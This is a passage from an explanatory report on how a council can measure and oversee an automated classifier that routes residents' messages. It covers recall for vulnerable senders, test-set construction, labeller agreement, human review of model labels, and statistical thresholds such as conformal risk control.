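If a woman writes at 9 p.m. on Friday that her partner has threatened her, and the office opens at 9 a.m. on Monday, her message waits for 60 hours. An office open from nine to five on weekdays is closed for 128 of the 168 hours in a week. If messages arrived evenly, about 61 of the 80 from or about vulnerable people would come in while it was closed. The true number is probably lower, since people write more during the day.

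Bobbi's operators work around the clock. A 16-year-old whose father was making threats at home messaged Bobbi because he could not safely make a call. Bobbi flagged the conversation and offered him an operator, and officers went to the house. Derby City Council says its phone and web assistants also run day and night, but residents can choose to speak to a human adviser only during office hours. One of the assistants has answered questions about adult social care since May 2025, so a caller with an urgent care problem may reach it when no adviser is available.

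A council needs an officer on duty whom the system can alert by phone, and a second person to alert if the first does not open the case within, say, 15 minutes. The officer can ring the sender, or ask the police to visit if there is an address but no phone number.

The ordinary detector for vulnerable people raises too many false alarms to trigger out-of-hours alerts to the duty officer. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it would wrongly flag 996 messages a month, about 760 of them out of hours. The duty officer would get about 25 false alarms a day and would soon stop answering. For these alerts, the council needs a narrower detector that flags only immediate danger, such as threats, suicidal statements or a child alone. Other flagged messages can wait until the next working day, and their senders will at least have the emergency numbers.

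### What "resolved without staff" counts

Reports on automated services often give the share of conversations that end without involving staff. In Derby, an assistant called Darcie handles general council enquiries, and another called Ali handles enquiries from tenants of Derby Homes, which manages council housing. The council states that 54% of Darcie's cases and 44% of Ali's are "answered without any input from staff".

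An older Derby figure shows how much may depend on the definition. The council's slides in the Local Government Association's *Transforming Using AI Technology* give a 43% "deflection" rate, against a target of 21%. Computer Weekly described the 43% as enquiries that the assistants had resolved. But according to Derby News (2024), a local blog critical of the assistants, a council officer had told a scrutiny meeting in December 2023 that deflection included diverting callers to another channel. Under that definition, a caller who was sent to the website and could not find the answer would count as a success. It is unclear whether the newer figures use the same definition.

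West Bridgford Wire's *AI saves council £12m and fills 100 vacant jobs* reports that councillors had passed on complaints from residents who struggled to get past the assistants to the council, and that one meeting heard Darcie had difficulty with the local dialect. The council reports that 77% of those who give feedback on Darcie's web version describe the experience as positive, but people who gave up may be less likely to leave feedback.

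The published figures for Bobbi conflict. In Reading Today's *Police reveal how AI chatbot is changing the way the public reports* (2026), the forces say Bobbi handles about 200 conversations a day and resolves about 45% without staff. Salesforce also gives 200 a day but claims 75%, a difference of 60 conversations a day. In October, Isle of Wight Radio's *Police AI Assistant Shortlisted For National Innovation Award* (2026) repeated the 75% figure but put the total since the launch at only "more than 10,000" interactions, although 200 a day would have produced over 60,000. The numbers may cover different forces, periods or definitions of "resolved".

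The police also report that Bobbi identifies at least one high-risk case every day. This is good evidence that people in danger use such channels, even when the service is meant for minor questions. Bobbi's recall can't be calculated from this figure, because nobody has reported how many high-risk conversations it missed.

A council should break down the total of calls that end without staff by outcome. For example, if 54 calls in 100 end this way, 30 callers might have got an answer, 15 might have been given a web address and 9 might have hung up. The DWP's phone assistant, which takes about a million calls a month, keeps a log that makes this check possible. DWP's *Conversational Platform* lists wrong signposting as a risk and describes detailed reports of what each caller said and what the system did next.

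### The load on staff

The council's classifier raises 970 false alarms a month. At six minutes each, they take 97 hours, or about three-fifths of a full-time job. At £24 an hour, that costs £2,328.

The extra work is smaller than this if the council uses an allow-list, because a false alarm adds work only if the message would otherwise have received an automatic reply. If 40% of the false alarms concern subjects on the allow-list, 388 messages move from software to staff and add about 39 hours of work. Staff would have read the other 582 anyway.

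More detectors mean more false alarms. If the council ran three, and each independently flagged a random 5% of the 19,400 messages that are not sensitive, they would wrongly flag about 2,770 messages in total, which would take up 277 hours. To keep the total at 970, the council would have to limit each detector's false alarm rate to 1.7%, and a threshold that strict would probably lower recall. The council has to choose the number of detectors, their thresholds and the number of staff together.

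Too few staff can do more damage than a weak classifier. Reading all 1,540 flagged messages takes 154 hours at six minutes each. If staff have only 120 hours, 340 messages are still unread at the end of the month. If staff read messages in order of arrival, about 126 of the unread ones are sensitive, four times as many as the classifier misses. The people who sent them will eventually get an answer, but for some it will come after their deadline.

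### Staff who defer to the label

If a message arrives already labelled, staff may read it the way the label suggests. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 people, who sorted texts into categories that required judgement. People who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them, so their labels became more like the model's. They worked no faster but felt more confident.

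This means a council officer can check a message and still accept a wrong label, such as "council tax payment" for the message about the mother who has stopped eating. Frequent false alarms could have the opposite effect and lead officers to distrust the flags. Nearly two flags in three are wrong, so an officer who has cleared ten in a row may clear the eleventh without reading it properly.

One remedy is to hide the label until the reviewer has judged the message. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this method to label texts in several languages, and the model then flagged some examples that people had overlooked. Another remedy is to show two conflicting suggestions, as in *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), so that the reviewer has to choose between them instead of accepting a single suggestion.

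Hiding the label makes review slower. In a very small test with two people and 40 texts, *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found that working without the model's labels took about 50% longer, while agreement fell only slightly. If review time rose from six minutes to nine for all 1,540 flagged messages, the council would need another 77 staff hours a month. It could instead hide the label on a random sample and compare those decisions with ones made by staff who saw the label. Alerts about immediate danger should always show the warning first, because speed matters more there than an independent judgement.

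These experiments used annotators, not council officers with a queue of residents. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most experiments on human oversight use artificial checking tasks, and researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real work. In one exception, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Langer and Baum (2026) followed eight tutors overseeing an AI learning assistant for three months. They describe oversight as demanding and often poor work, and conclude that interface design can improve only some aspects of it.

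Officers need time and authority to correct the classifier, and a better screen cannot supply either. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person officially reviews the output but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to change it. An officer who must clear 20 messages an hour has three minutes for each. If she also needs a manager's approval to overrule a label, she will probably leave it unchanged. The council should let any officer change a label, stop a reply or call in another team without permission, and should not set targets for how many flags officers clear.

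Software can still make staff better at this work. In a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, gave child protection workers algorithmic support while they decided which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the agency's surveillance of Black children decreased. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites another randomised trial, in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. In both trials, the software advised people who already had the authority to decide. An officer who receives a flagged message needs the same authority, with the classifier's label as one piece of evidence.

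## Building a test set from real messages

The council in the example cannot know whether its classifier catches 95% of sensitive messages until it tests the classifier on its own mail. It needs a test set, which is a collection of messages that people have already labelled correctly. If the test set leaves out the hard messages, a poor classifier will look safe.

### Drawing the messages

The messages should come from the channel the software will answer, because people write differently from one channel to another. *Mind the Gap* (2025) trained a classifier on 13,000 opening messages from chats between people, then tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots, which often differ from those in style or structure. A council that wants to automate its web chat therefore cannot rely on a test set of emails.

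The sample should also cover a full year, because council tax bills go out in spring and heating fails in winter. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) warns that sampling from a short period, especially one around a particular event, can severely limit how well a system works at other times. Deletion rules can make a full year of messages hard to collect. The Foreign Office's triage tool, for example, keeps data for only 60 days. A council with a similar rule would have to set aside a random sample every month, including messages that staff forwarded or never answered.

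The council then has to keep the test messages separate from everything it uses to build or tune the system. Suppose 200 residents send the same template letter about a library closure. If 150 copies go into the training data and 50 into the test set, those 50 will inflate the classifier's score because it was trained on the same letter. All messages from one person, thread or campaign should therefore go into the same set. Nobody who writes prompts, picks trigger words or sets thresholds should see the test messages. If the team studies the classifier's mistakes and changes the prompt, it should use new messages for the next test.

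### Finding enough rare cases

The council needs to test the classifier on 299 sensitive messages, with no misses, to be 95% confident that its recall is at least 99%. About one in 250 messages is from or about a vulnerable person, so finding 299 of these by random sampling means reading about 75,000 messages, nearly four months' mail. If each message takes a minute to label, two labellers would need about 2,500 hours between them, costing £60,000 at £24 an hour. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes the same inefficiency in testing systems that look for fraud and rare diseases.

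The easiest alternative is to search the year's messages for words such as "abuse", "suicide" and "eviction". A test set built this way makes recall look too high because it leaves out sensitive messages that contain none of the search words, such as the son's email about his mother's unopened post, and the classifier is most likely to miss those messages too.

Researchers who study online abuse have faced this problem for years. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) found that existing detectors did far worse on tweets collected without a word list. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023), a competition to detect sexism, combined six ways of finding posts because using only one makes the sample more prone to bias. For *ConvAbuse* (2021), researchers divided chatbot conversations into six groups by how many sentences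 contained listed words, including one group with none, and sampled at random from each.

The council can also start from its safeguarding referrals, complaints and legal cases, and trace each one back to the person's first message. This finds people who wrote without using obvious warning words. But a referral exists only because somebody noticed the problem, so messages that staff overlooked will be missing. The council can recover some of them by checking whether people whose cases began another way had written to it earlier. If an ambulance crew referred a woman in June, and she had emailed about her rent in May, staff should read that email and include it if it gave reason for concern.

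Stratified sampling is more work but less biased. The council sorts messages into groups that are likely to contain many or few sensitive cases, reads some from each group, and then weights the results by the size of the group. Suppose it sorts a year's 240,000 messages by the score from the detector it is testing, which flags everything above 50%. Staff read 1,000 messages from each group:

| Detector's score | Messages in the year | Sensitive messages found in 1,000 | Messages that each one represents | Estimated total |
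|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 3,000 | 240 | 3 | 720 |
| 5% to 50% | 17,000 | 10 | 17 | 170 |
| Below 5% | 220,000 | 0 | 220 | 0 |

Staff find 250 messages from or about vulnerable people, compared with about 12 in a random sample of 3,000. The detector seems to catch 240 of the 250, or 96%, without weights, but 720 of an estimated 890, or 81%, once weights are applied.

Even 81% may be too high. If the bottom group contains 70 such messages, the detector's true recall is 75%, but a sample of 1,000 will contain none of them about seven times in ten. If staff find one, it represents 220 messages and the estimate drops to 65%. The council should therefore read many more messages from the bottom group. If it read 10,000, each one found would represent only 22. Because some cases count for much more than others, 299 cases from a stratified sample also give weaker evidence than 299 from a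 random one.

Gray, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, used stratified sampling at the Reserve Bank of Australia to test software that finds paragraphs about wages in notes of meetings with firms. In 1,000 simulated samples of 600 paragraphs, the variance of the recall estimate was 0.034 with random sampling and 0.014 with 60 paragraphs from each of ten groups. This reduction depended on the low-scoring groups containing very few paragraphs about wages, which the researchers had only spot-checked.

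They also averaged an accuracy measure across the groups, weighting each group by its size. To calculate recall, the council should first add up the weighted counts across the groups, as in the table, because recall is undefined for a group in which staff find no sensitive messages.

Sorting messages by the scores of several different models makes it less likely that the detector's misses all end up in the bottom group. Rahman and colleagues trained five kinds of model on five older datasets, then labelled a random selection of the tweets that at least one model scored above a threshold. Labellers judged 14.1% of these tweets hateful, whereas less than 3% of tweets in random samples are hateful. This method would still leave out a message that every model scores low, so the council also needs to read some messages chosen at random.

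### What synthetic messages can test

A language model can write thousands of test messages that are already labelled, because the prompt specifies the type of message, such as "a complaint about a late repair". But these messages may be nothing like the ones residents send.

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared 1,851 generated questions for a Warsaw university's chatbot with 322 questions that students said they had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, and the students' averaged 6.8, such as "Session end date?" Of the students' questions, 49% had no single right page, because they were too vague or needed live or personal information. The generated set contained no such questions. When there was a right page, the software found it among its top five results for 82–90% of the generated questions, depending on the set-up, but for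 only 53–55% of the students' questions. The students were answering a survey, not using the chatbot, so its real users might write differently.

Synthetic tests can also make a system look worse than it is. At the Danish National Encyclopedia, generated queries suggested that more than 90% of searches needed help from a language model, but only 27.8% of real searches did (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026, *The Coverage Illusion*). Both studies tested search, which is a different task from spotting complaints. Still, they show that a council cannot correct a synthetic result by subtracting a few points, because it does not know whether the result is too high or too low.

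Asking the model to imitate particular people may not help much. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, compared four ChatGPT models with 240 people, some of whom spoke English as a second language. The models' vocabulary differed from the people's on all six measures, and the newer models were less like people than the older ones. In *Generating Completions for Broca's Aphasic Sentences Using Large Language Models* (2024), a simple classifier easily distinguished synthetic sentences from real ones by people with aphasia, a language disorder. A council that tested its system on imitated messages from disabled residents might learn little about how the system treats real ones.

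Using a language model to label the test set can also bias the results. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) found bias in search tests where language models had written the queries, the labels or both. If the same model writes the messages, labels them and then classifies them, it may make the same mistake at each step, and the test would then count its wrong answers as correct.

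Even a careful test on simulated messages doesn't show whether a filter would catch the same share of real ones. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a test on 1,800 simulated messages that clinicians had labelled. The filter caught 99.0% of the mental health crises and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the other messages. If those rates held for the council's real messages, the filter would correctly flag 79 of the 80 about vulnerable people and raise 159 false alarms, a precision of 33%.

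The largest gap between scores on test sets and on real messages appears in *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study of hate speech detectors. Average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks hateful posts above others, was 87.2% on tests built around known difficulties, 40% on earlier research datasets and 9.4% on random samples of one day's tweets. Part of the gap arises because hateful posts are rare. They made up only 0.7% of the random tweets, so a detector that ranked those tweets at random would score about 0.7%. Detectors also struggled to tell hateful posts from merely offensive ones, which were far more common.

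Synthetic messages are useful for testing situations the council has not yet faced, such as the evacuation of a tower block. The council learns much more when the classifier fails on a realistic one, because it has found a weakness to fix, than when the classifier passes. Staff should therefore report these results separately and leave them out of the recall figure.

### Writers and formats to include

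A random sample will contain few messages from small groups, so the council should add more from each and weight them in the same way. The sample needs messages from people who write in a second language or use translation software, disabled people, children, and relatives or advisers who write for someone else. The council often does not know who sent a message, but labellers can record what they see, such as signs of translation.

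*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found substantial racial bias in every dataset it tested and recommended looking first at how people collect and label the data. Tonneau and colleagues found an average precision of 23.1% for five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. A council cannot assume that its English results apply to the messages it receives in Urdu.

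The test set should include long email threads, one-line replies, web forms, scanned handwriting and photos of letters. Each message should enter the system exactly as it arrived. If staff type out the handwritten letters first, the test won't show whether the scanner garbles them.

The test set also needs distressing messages with their original wording. The Foreign Office's tool uses language models behind a Microsoft content filter, which can prevent a useful result if it classes an email as offensive or too sensitive. The department labels such emails as offensive so that staff can review them. If a council used a similar filter, an email describing sexual abuse might trigger it, and the council should find out before launch where that email would go.

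### Labelling the messages

The labelling guide defines each category, with examples of what does and does not belong in it. Menzner and Leidner (2026) say in *Multi-Label Agreement* that writing a guide typically takes several rounds of trial labelling and revision. Tonneau and colleagues had each labeller practise on 100 posts at a time until their agreement score reached 0.7.

The guide must also specify what labellers may look up. They need the sender's contact history to recognise a repeat report as a complaint. Without it, they would mark the report as routine, and the test would count the same mistake by the classifier as correct. They should ignore anything that happened after the message arrived, because no one reading it then could have known about it.

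Two trained people then label each message independently, without seeing the classifier's label, and answer a separate question for each kind of sensitive case. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two labellers worked independently and then settled their differences by discussion. But a council's labellers may not know what counts as an information request or a safeguarding concern, so a complaints officer, a lawyer or information officer, and a safeguarding social worker should settle the disputes in their own fields. They should record their reasons so that the council can improve the guide and correct earlier labels.

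Some disputes will remain because the message itself is ambiguous. The council should count such messages as sensitive, since reading them takes staff little time, and report its results with and without them.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two labellers read 5,000 messages and decide whether each is from or about a vulnerable person:

| | Second labeller: yes | Second labeller: no |
|---|---|---|
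| First labeller: yes | 12 | 8 |
| First labeller: no | 8 | 4,972 |

They agree on 4,984 messages, or 99.7%, but almost all of those are routine. Positive agreement, which ignores the messages that both marked "no", is much lower:

positive agreement = (2 × 12) / (2 × 12 + 8 + 8) = 60%

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement (99.68%), and p_e is the agreement they would reach if each said "yes" at random to 0.4% of messages (99.20%). This gives a kappa of 0.60. Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement, uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement, 0.8% in this example, and gives 0.997. A supplier could choose whichever number looked best, so Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main measure in advance and reporting at least one other.

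Kappa can also be misleadingly low when almost every item gets the same label. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for scores that were identical between raters 78.6% of the time. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, kappa fell to zero in some samples because one labeller gave every item the same label. In *BAIT* (2026), a study of biased wording in news articles, the rarest category had the lowest kappa. The council should therefore publish the four counts in the table and the positive agreement for each kind of sensitive case, without averaging in easy categories such as "parks", because everyone agrees that most messages are not about parks.

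High agreement does not prove that the labels are right, since both labellers can miss the same message. The table gives a rough way to estimate how often this happens. Each labeller found 20 cases, and 12 were the same. If their misses were independent, the total would be about

20 × 20 / 12 = 33

Together the labellers found 28, so about five more are still hidden among the 4,972 messages that both marked "no". The real number is probably higher, because both labellers are likely to miss the same vague messages. Messages that both marked "no" wouldn't reach a specialist through a dispute, so specialists should also read a random sample of them.

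### Protecting the people who wrote

The test set will contain some of the most private messages the council receives, so the council should first carry out a data protection impact assessment, as the DWP and the Foreign Office did for their tools. It should also restrict who can read the messages, set a date for deleting them, and keep them on its own systems. The supplier can run its classifier on those systems and receive only the results.

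Labellers do not need real names, so staff can replace them with invented ones. Leaving blanks instead would make the text unlike the messages the classifier will receive in use. Details of illness or violence have to stay because the label depends on them, but they may still identify the person. The council should therefore treat the test set as personal data even after the names are changed.

A small team should keep a secure list linking each message to its sender, so that if a labeller finds a message from somebody in danger that nobody acted on, safeguarding staff can identify the sender the same day. Rahman and colleagues warn that prolonged exposure to disturbing content carries health risks, so the council should also limit labellers' hours on this work and offer them support.

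The council should also tell residents that it uses their messages to test software. *AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, 2025) reports that the DWP's impact assessment for its letter scanner said people whose letters it scanned "do not need to know about their involvement". Meagan Levin of the charity Turn2us objected to processing people's medical and financial details without their knowledge and consent. The council can at least explain the testing in its privacy notice, along with how it protects the messages and whom to contact with an objection.

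### The DWP's letter scanner

DWP's letter scanner lists people who may be vulnerable. Before launch, its developers tested it on at least 15 synthetic documents for each theme, some publicly available examples and two real letters, which were redacted. DWP says the model performed "without failure" on this test set.

Fifteen documents are too few to establish this for any one theme. A scanner that missed one letter in ten about domestic abuse would still get all 15 right about one time in five. The developers also used the test documents to adjust the thresholds and the labels' wording, so a perfect score partly reflects how well they fitted the scanner to those documents. The team responsible for vulnerable customers did provide some expert input by supplying the dummy letters from which developers generated the synthetic ones.

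After launch, staff reviewed the scanner's output every day and adjusted the thresholds further. This was a better test because it used real letters. The DWP says precision improved but publishes no figures for precision or recall. If staff reviewed only the letters the scanner flagged, they could find false alarms but not misses. If they also read 50 unflagged letters a day, the department would have about 1,000 a month from which to estimate how many the scanner misses.

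The scanner also removes personal data and protected characteristics before it analyses a letter. Disability is a protected characteristic, so a sentence such as "I'm deaf and can't use your phone line" could lose the word "deaf", its most important detail. The department does not report testing for this. Measuring how often it happens would require comparing real letters before and after redaction.

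A letter that the scanner misses should still reach staff, as with the DWP's journal tool, because the scanner adds to existing casework and does not replace it.

### The Foreign Office's triage tool

The Foreign Office has published more figures, and they are harder to interpret. Its correspondence mailbox receives an average of 30,540 emails a month. One model assigns each email to a category, which determines whether the system forwards it, suggests a standard reply or opens a case. The Foreign Office reports an accuracy of 0.73 for this model. Further on, it reports an accuracy of about 0.6 for the replacement, a set of instructions for GPT-4.1, and adds that the old model "was found as ~0.34".

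If both figures for the old model refer to the same task, its accuracy was less than half the figure from the earlier test. FCDO does not explain the gap. It trained the model on 454 records made from anonymised emails and examples written by staff, and it cut the emails to the main portion that indicated the category. If the score of 0.73 came from similar extracts, the test may have been too easy, because real emails also contain greetings, background and sometimes a second request.

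The mail may also have changed. The tool went live in March 2024, and a new war or petition can fill a mailbox with messages on subjects missing from older training records. Or the department may have changed the categories, or marked the answers more strictly the second time.

Chance alone is a less likely explanation for the 39-point gap, unless one of the tests was very small. If FCDO had held back a fifth of its records for the first test, about 90 emails, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way.

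The department could narrow down the cause by running the old model on the same emails twice, once in full and once trimmed to the main portion. If accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.34, the trimming would have caused the drop. If accuracy was near 0.34 both times, the department could compare emails from 2024 with recent ones.

The replacement's score has the same problem, because FCDO does not say how many emails were in the test or which ones. If an accuracy of 0.6 applied to the whole mailbox, about 12,200 emails a month would get the wrong category. Another part of the system decides whether an email needs a response, and it scored 0.9 in acceptance testing. FCDO does not say whether its mistakes would have sent unnecessary replies or left people without a reply they needed.

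Staff limit the damage, since they review every email after the software has sorted it, can change the category, and sign off the replies.

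## Measuring errors and setting a pass mark

With a labelled test set, the council can count the system's mistakes. Before it lets the system reply on its own, it has to set a pass mark, which defines how many mistakes are too many and how sure the council must be of the count. The council should agree on the pass mark before anybody sees the results, because a team that has spent months on a system can find reasons to accept almost any score.

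### Recall for each category and for the whole routing

The test should run the whole routing system with the allow-list, fixed rules, detectors and record checks switched on, since together they determine what a resident receives. The record checks should use the council's records as they stood when each message arrived. Otherwise a check may find a safeguarding case that was opened because of the message, and the system will appear to catch a message it would have missed at the time.

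The council should count flags and automatic replies separately, because the allow-list can send a sensitive message to staff even when no detector or rule has flagged it. In an invented test on one month's 600 sensitive messages, the routing flags 570, leaves 18 for staff to find in the general queue, and answers 12:

| Category | Messages | Flagged | Unflagged, but sent to staff | Answered automatically | Recall of the flags | Recall of the whole routing |
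|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 400 | 388 | 12 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| Legal queries | 120 | 116 | 4 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| From or about vulnerable people | 80 | 66 | 2 | 12 | 83% | 85% |
| Total | 600 | 570 | 18 | 12 | 95% | 98% |

The routing misses 12 of the 600 sensitive messages, so its overall recall is 98%. But all 12 are among the 80 messages from or about vulnerable people, so recall for that group is 85%, and about one in seven of these messages gets a standard reply. This is hard to see in the overall figure because two-thirds of the sensitive messages are complaints.

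For simplicity, the table puts each message in one category. In a real test, a message that belongs to two categories should count in both. For example, a tenant may email about her broken heating and her baby's chest problems. If the system flags the email only as a complaint, it has found the complaint but missed the risk to the baby, and staff will read the email, but perhaps days too late.

The council can also run the same messages with one check switched off at a time. If recall stays the same without the second detector, that detector adds only false alarms.

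### How many messages a claim needs

If the routing misses 1% of sensitive messages, the chance that it handles n of them in a row correctly is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 messages. A perfect result on 100 sensitive messages is therefore weak evidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below m, the council needs enough messages that a system with a miss rate of m would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect result:

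(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − m)

For a miss rate below 1%, n is 299, and for one below 0.5%, it is 598. Three divided by the miss rate is a good approximation of n.

If the council allows one miss, it has to add the chance of exactly one miss to the chance of none:

(1 − m)ⁿ + n × m × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

Allowing one miss raises n from 299 to 473 for a miss rate below 1%. The larger test supports the same claim, but a good system is less likely to fail it by bad luck. A system that misses one message in 1,000 has a 74% chance of passing the 299-message test, which allows no misses, and a 92% chance of passing the 473-message test.

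The council must choose between the two tests before it starts. If it plans to test 299 messages but adds another 174 after finding one miss, for a total of 473, a system with a 1% miss rate gets a second chance to pass. Its overall chance of passing then rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

These numbers apply to each category separately. The council receives 80 messages a month from or about vulnerable people, so 299 messages is almost four months' worth and 598 is seven and a half months' worth. Even if the council found and tested all 960 messages from a full year and the routing missed none, the council could claim only that the miss rate was below about 0.3%.

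### Intervals and "100% accurate"

A test result is an estimate, and another sample of messages would give a slightly different one. A 95% confidence interval shows how much the estimate could vary by chance. If the council repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

In the example, the routing's overall recall is 98%, with an interval of about 96.5% to 98.9% using the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. Recall for vulnerable people is 85%, with a wider interval of about 76% to 91% because it rests on only 80 messages. The routing could therefore be missing anywhere from one vulnerable person in eleven to one in four. Both rates are unacceptable, so the council can reject the system without a larger test.

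"100% accurate" means little without the number tested. The table shows the highest miss rate that is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a test in which the system made no mistakes:

| Sensitive messages tested, with no misses | The true miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 598 | 0.5% |

The first row is the number of documents per theme with which the DWP tested its letter scanner.

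A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which messages were sampled. If labellers overlooked the same vague messages as the system, or the mail has changed since the test, the true miss rate can lie well outside the interval. The calculation also assumes that the messages are independent. Forty emails copied from one campaign letter give little more evidence than one, because the system will probably treat them all the same way.

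### Coverage against errors

The council can reduce misses by raising the score that a routine label needs before the system may reply. The system then answers fewer messages, so coverage falls and staff have more to do. These invented figures start from the routing above, which answers 7,384 messages a month:

| Minimum score for an automatic reply | Automatic replies a month | Coverage | Sensitive messages answered | Share of replies that went to sensitive cases |
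|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7,384 | 37% | 12 | 0.16% |
| 80% | 6,400 | 32% | 7 | 0.11% |
| 90% | 5,000 | 25% | 4 | 0.08% |
| 97% | 3,000 | 15% | 3 | 0.10% |

Moving the threshold from 50% to 90% prevents eight misses and sends 2,384 more messages to staff each month. At six minutes a message and £24 an hour, this costs about £5,700, or £715 for each miss prevented. Moving it from 90% to 97% costs another £4,800 and prevents only one more miss. If a harmful reply costs £6,000 on average and one miss in five does harm, as in the earlier cost example, preventing a miss is worth £1,200, which justifies the first change but not the second.

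The figures in the last column fall and then rise. At 97% the system answers fewer sensitive messages than at 90%, but it also answers far fewer routine ones, so sensitive messages make up a larger share of those it answers. Researchers call this share the selective risk, or the error rate among the cases the software decides itself. A council that watched only this figure would think the strictest threshold had made the system worse.

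A threshold helps only if wrong labels tend to get lower scores than right ones. The classifier gave high scores to its wrong labels on the three misses left at 97%, and raising the threshold further would mostly remove correct replies. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides the gap between a real system and an ideal one into five parts: ambiguous messages, a model too weak for the task, scores that rank messages in the wrong order, too little data, and differences between the test and live use. More data would not help with the ambiguous messages.

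### Choosing a threshold

If several thresholds are tried on the test set and the one that just meets the limit is chosen, it may have met the limit only by luck. The same test set can't then be used to check whether it did.

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 observations each. For each dataset, they chose the threshold at which the observed rate of the more serious error was just within 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better. Both methods put the estimated error rate right at the limit, so by chance the true rate is above it about as often as below.

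Their remedy is to aim for a miss rate below the target by a calculated margin. The council sets aside some sensitive messages that it uses neither to build the detector nor for the final test, and scores them with the detector. With 299 such messages, it sets the flagging threshold at the lowest score. It can then be 95% confident that the detector will miss fewer than 1% of new sensitive messages like these. With 473 messages, it can use the second-lowest score. These numbers match those for testing because the same formulas apply. With fewer than 299 messages, this method cannot support the claim at any threshold.

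If the lowest score were 2%, from one strangely worded email about a suicidal brother, the threshold would also be 2%, and the detector might flag half of the routine mail. The council could improve the detector, accept a higher miss rate, or collect 473 messages so that it could ignore the lowest score. It should not remove the email from the set for being unusual, because other unusual emails will arrive.

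Some kinds of sensitive case also matter more to the council than others. *HNPclassifier* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents software that ranks categories by importance and sets a separate limit for each on how often a case is mistaken for something less important, such as a safeguarding concern for a complaint. It then makes the other errors as rare as it can. The user has to supply the ranking, the limits and the acceptable chance of exceeding each limit. The method gives each message only one category, so it suits the choice of queue better than it suits the detectors, several of which can flag the same message.

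After choosing the threshold, the council tests the whole routing once on the messages it has kept back.

### Methods with statistical guarantees

Suppliers may offer a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Two well-known methods give different guarantees, and neither requires the classifier's scores to be well calibrated.

The first comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. It keeps the average of some measure of error below a chosen level, α. For a detector that either flags a sensitive message or misses it, the rule is to use the least cautious threshold for which

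(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 299 sensitive messages and a limit of 1%, the council may choose a threshold that misses two of them, since (2 + 1) / (299 + 1) is 1%. The test above allowed no misses because it gives a stronger guarantee. If many councils each drew their own 299 messages and set a threshold this way, their miss rates would average no more than 1%. But about 42% of the councils would have a miss rate above 1%, and no council would know whether its own rate was above the limit.

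The researchers found the same spread when they applied the method to software that outlines growths in images of the gut. They aimed to miss no more than 10% of each growth on average. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the share was above 10% in many trials.

The second method, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), is more demanding. The council lists the possible thresholds, tests whether the error rate at each one is below the limit, and keeps those that pass. The calculation allows for the number of thresholds tried, so the council can be, say, 95% confident that every threshold it keeps meets the limit. It can then choose whichever gives the most coverage.

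Under the simplest correction for trying many thresholds, a council that tried 20 would have to divide its 5% chance of error by 20, and would need 597 sensitive messages with no misses instead of 299. The paper describes a procedure that needs fewer messages. It starts with the most cautious threshold, moves one step at a time towards the least cautious, and stops at the first failure. It needs no correction as long as the council fixes the order beforehand.

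The two methods also differ in the errors they can limit. The original conformal risk control requires an error that never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. The number of sensitive messages answered meets this condition, but the share of replies that went to sensitive cases can rise, as the coverage table shows. Learn then Test can limit either. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends conformal risk control to errors that may rise and fall, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that such guarantees hold if the sample is large enough for the number of thresholds tried.

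All these guarantees depend on new messages resembling the ones used to set the threshold. Formally, the messages must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, or be independent draws from the same source. In a council inbox, both conditions fail whenever a flood, a new charge or a changed web form alters what people write. The guarantees also cover only the errors that the labels reveal.

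### Gaps between groups

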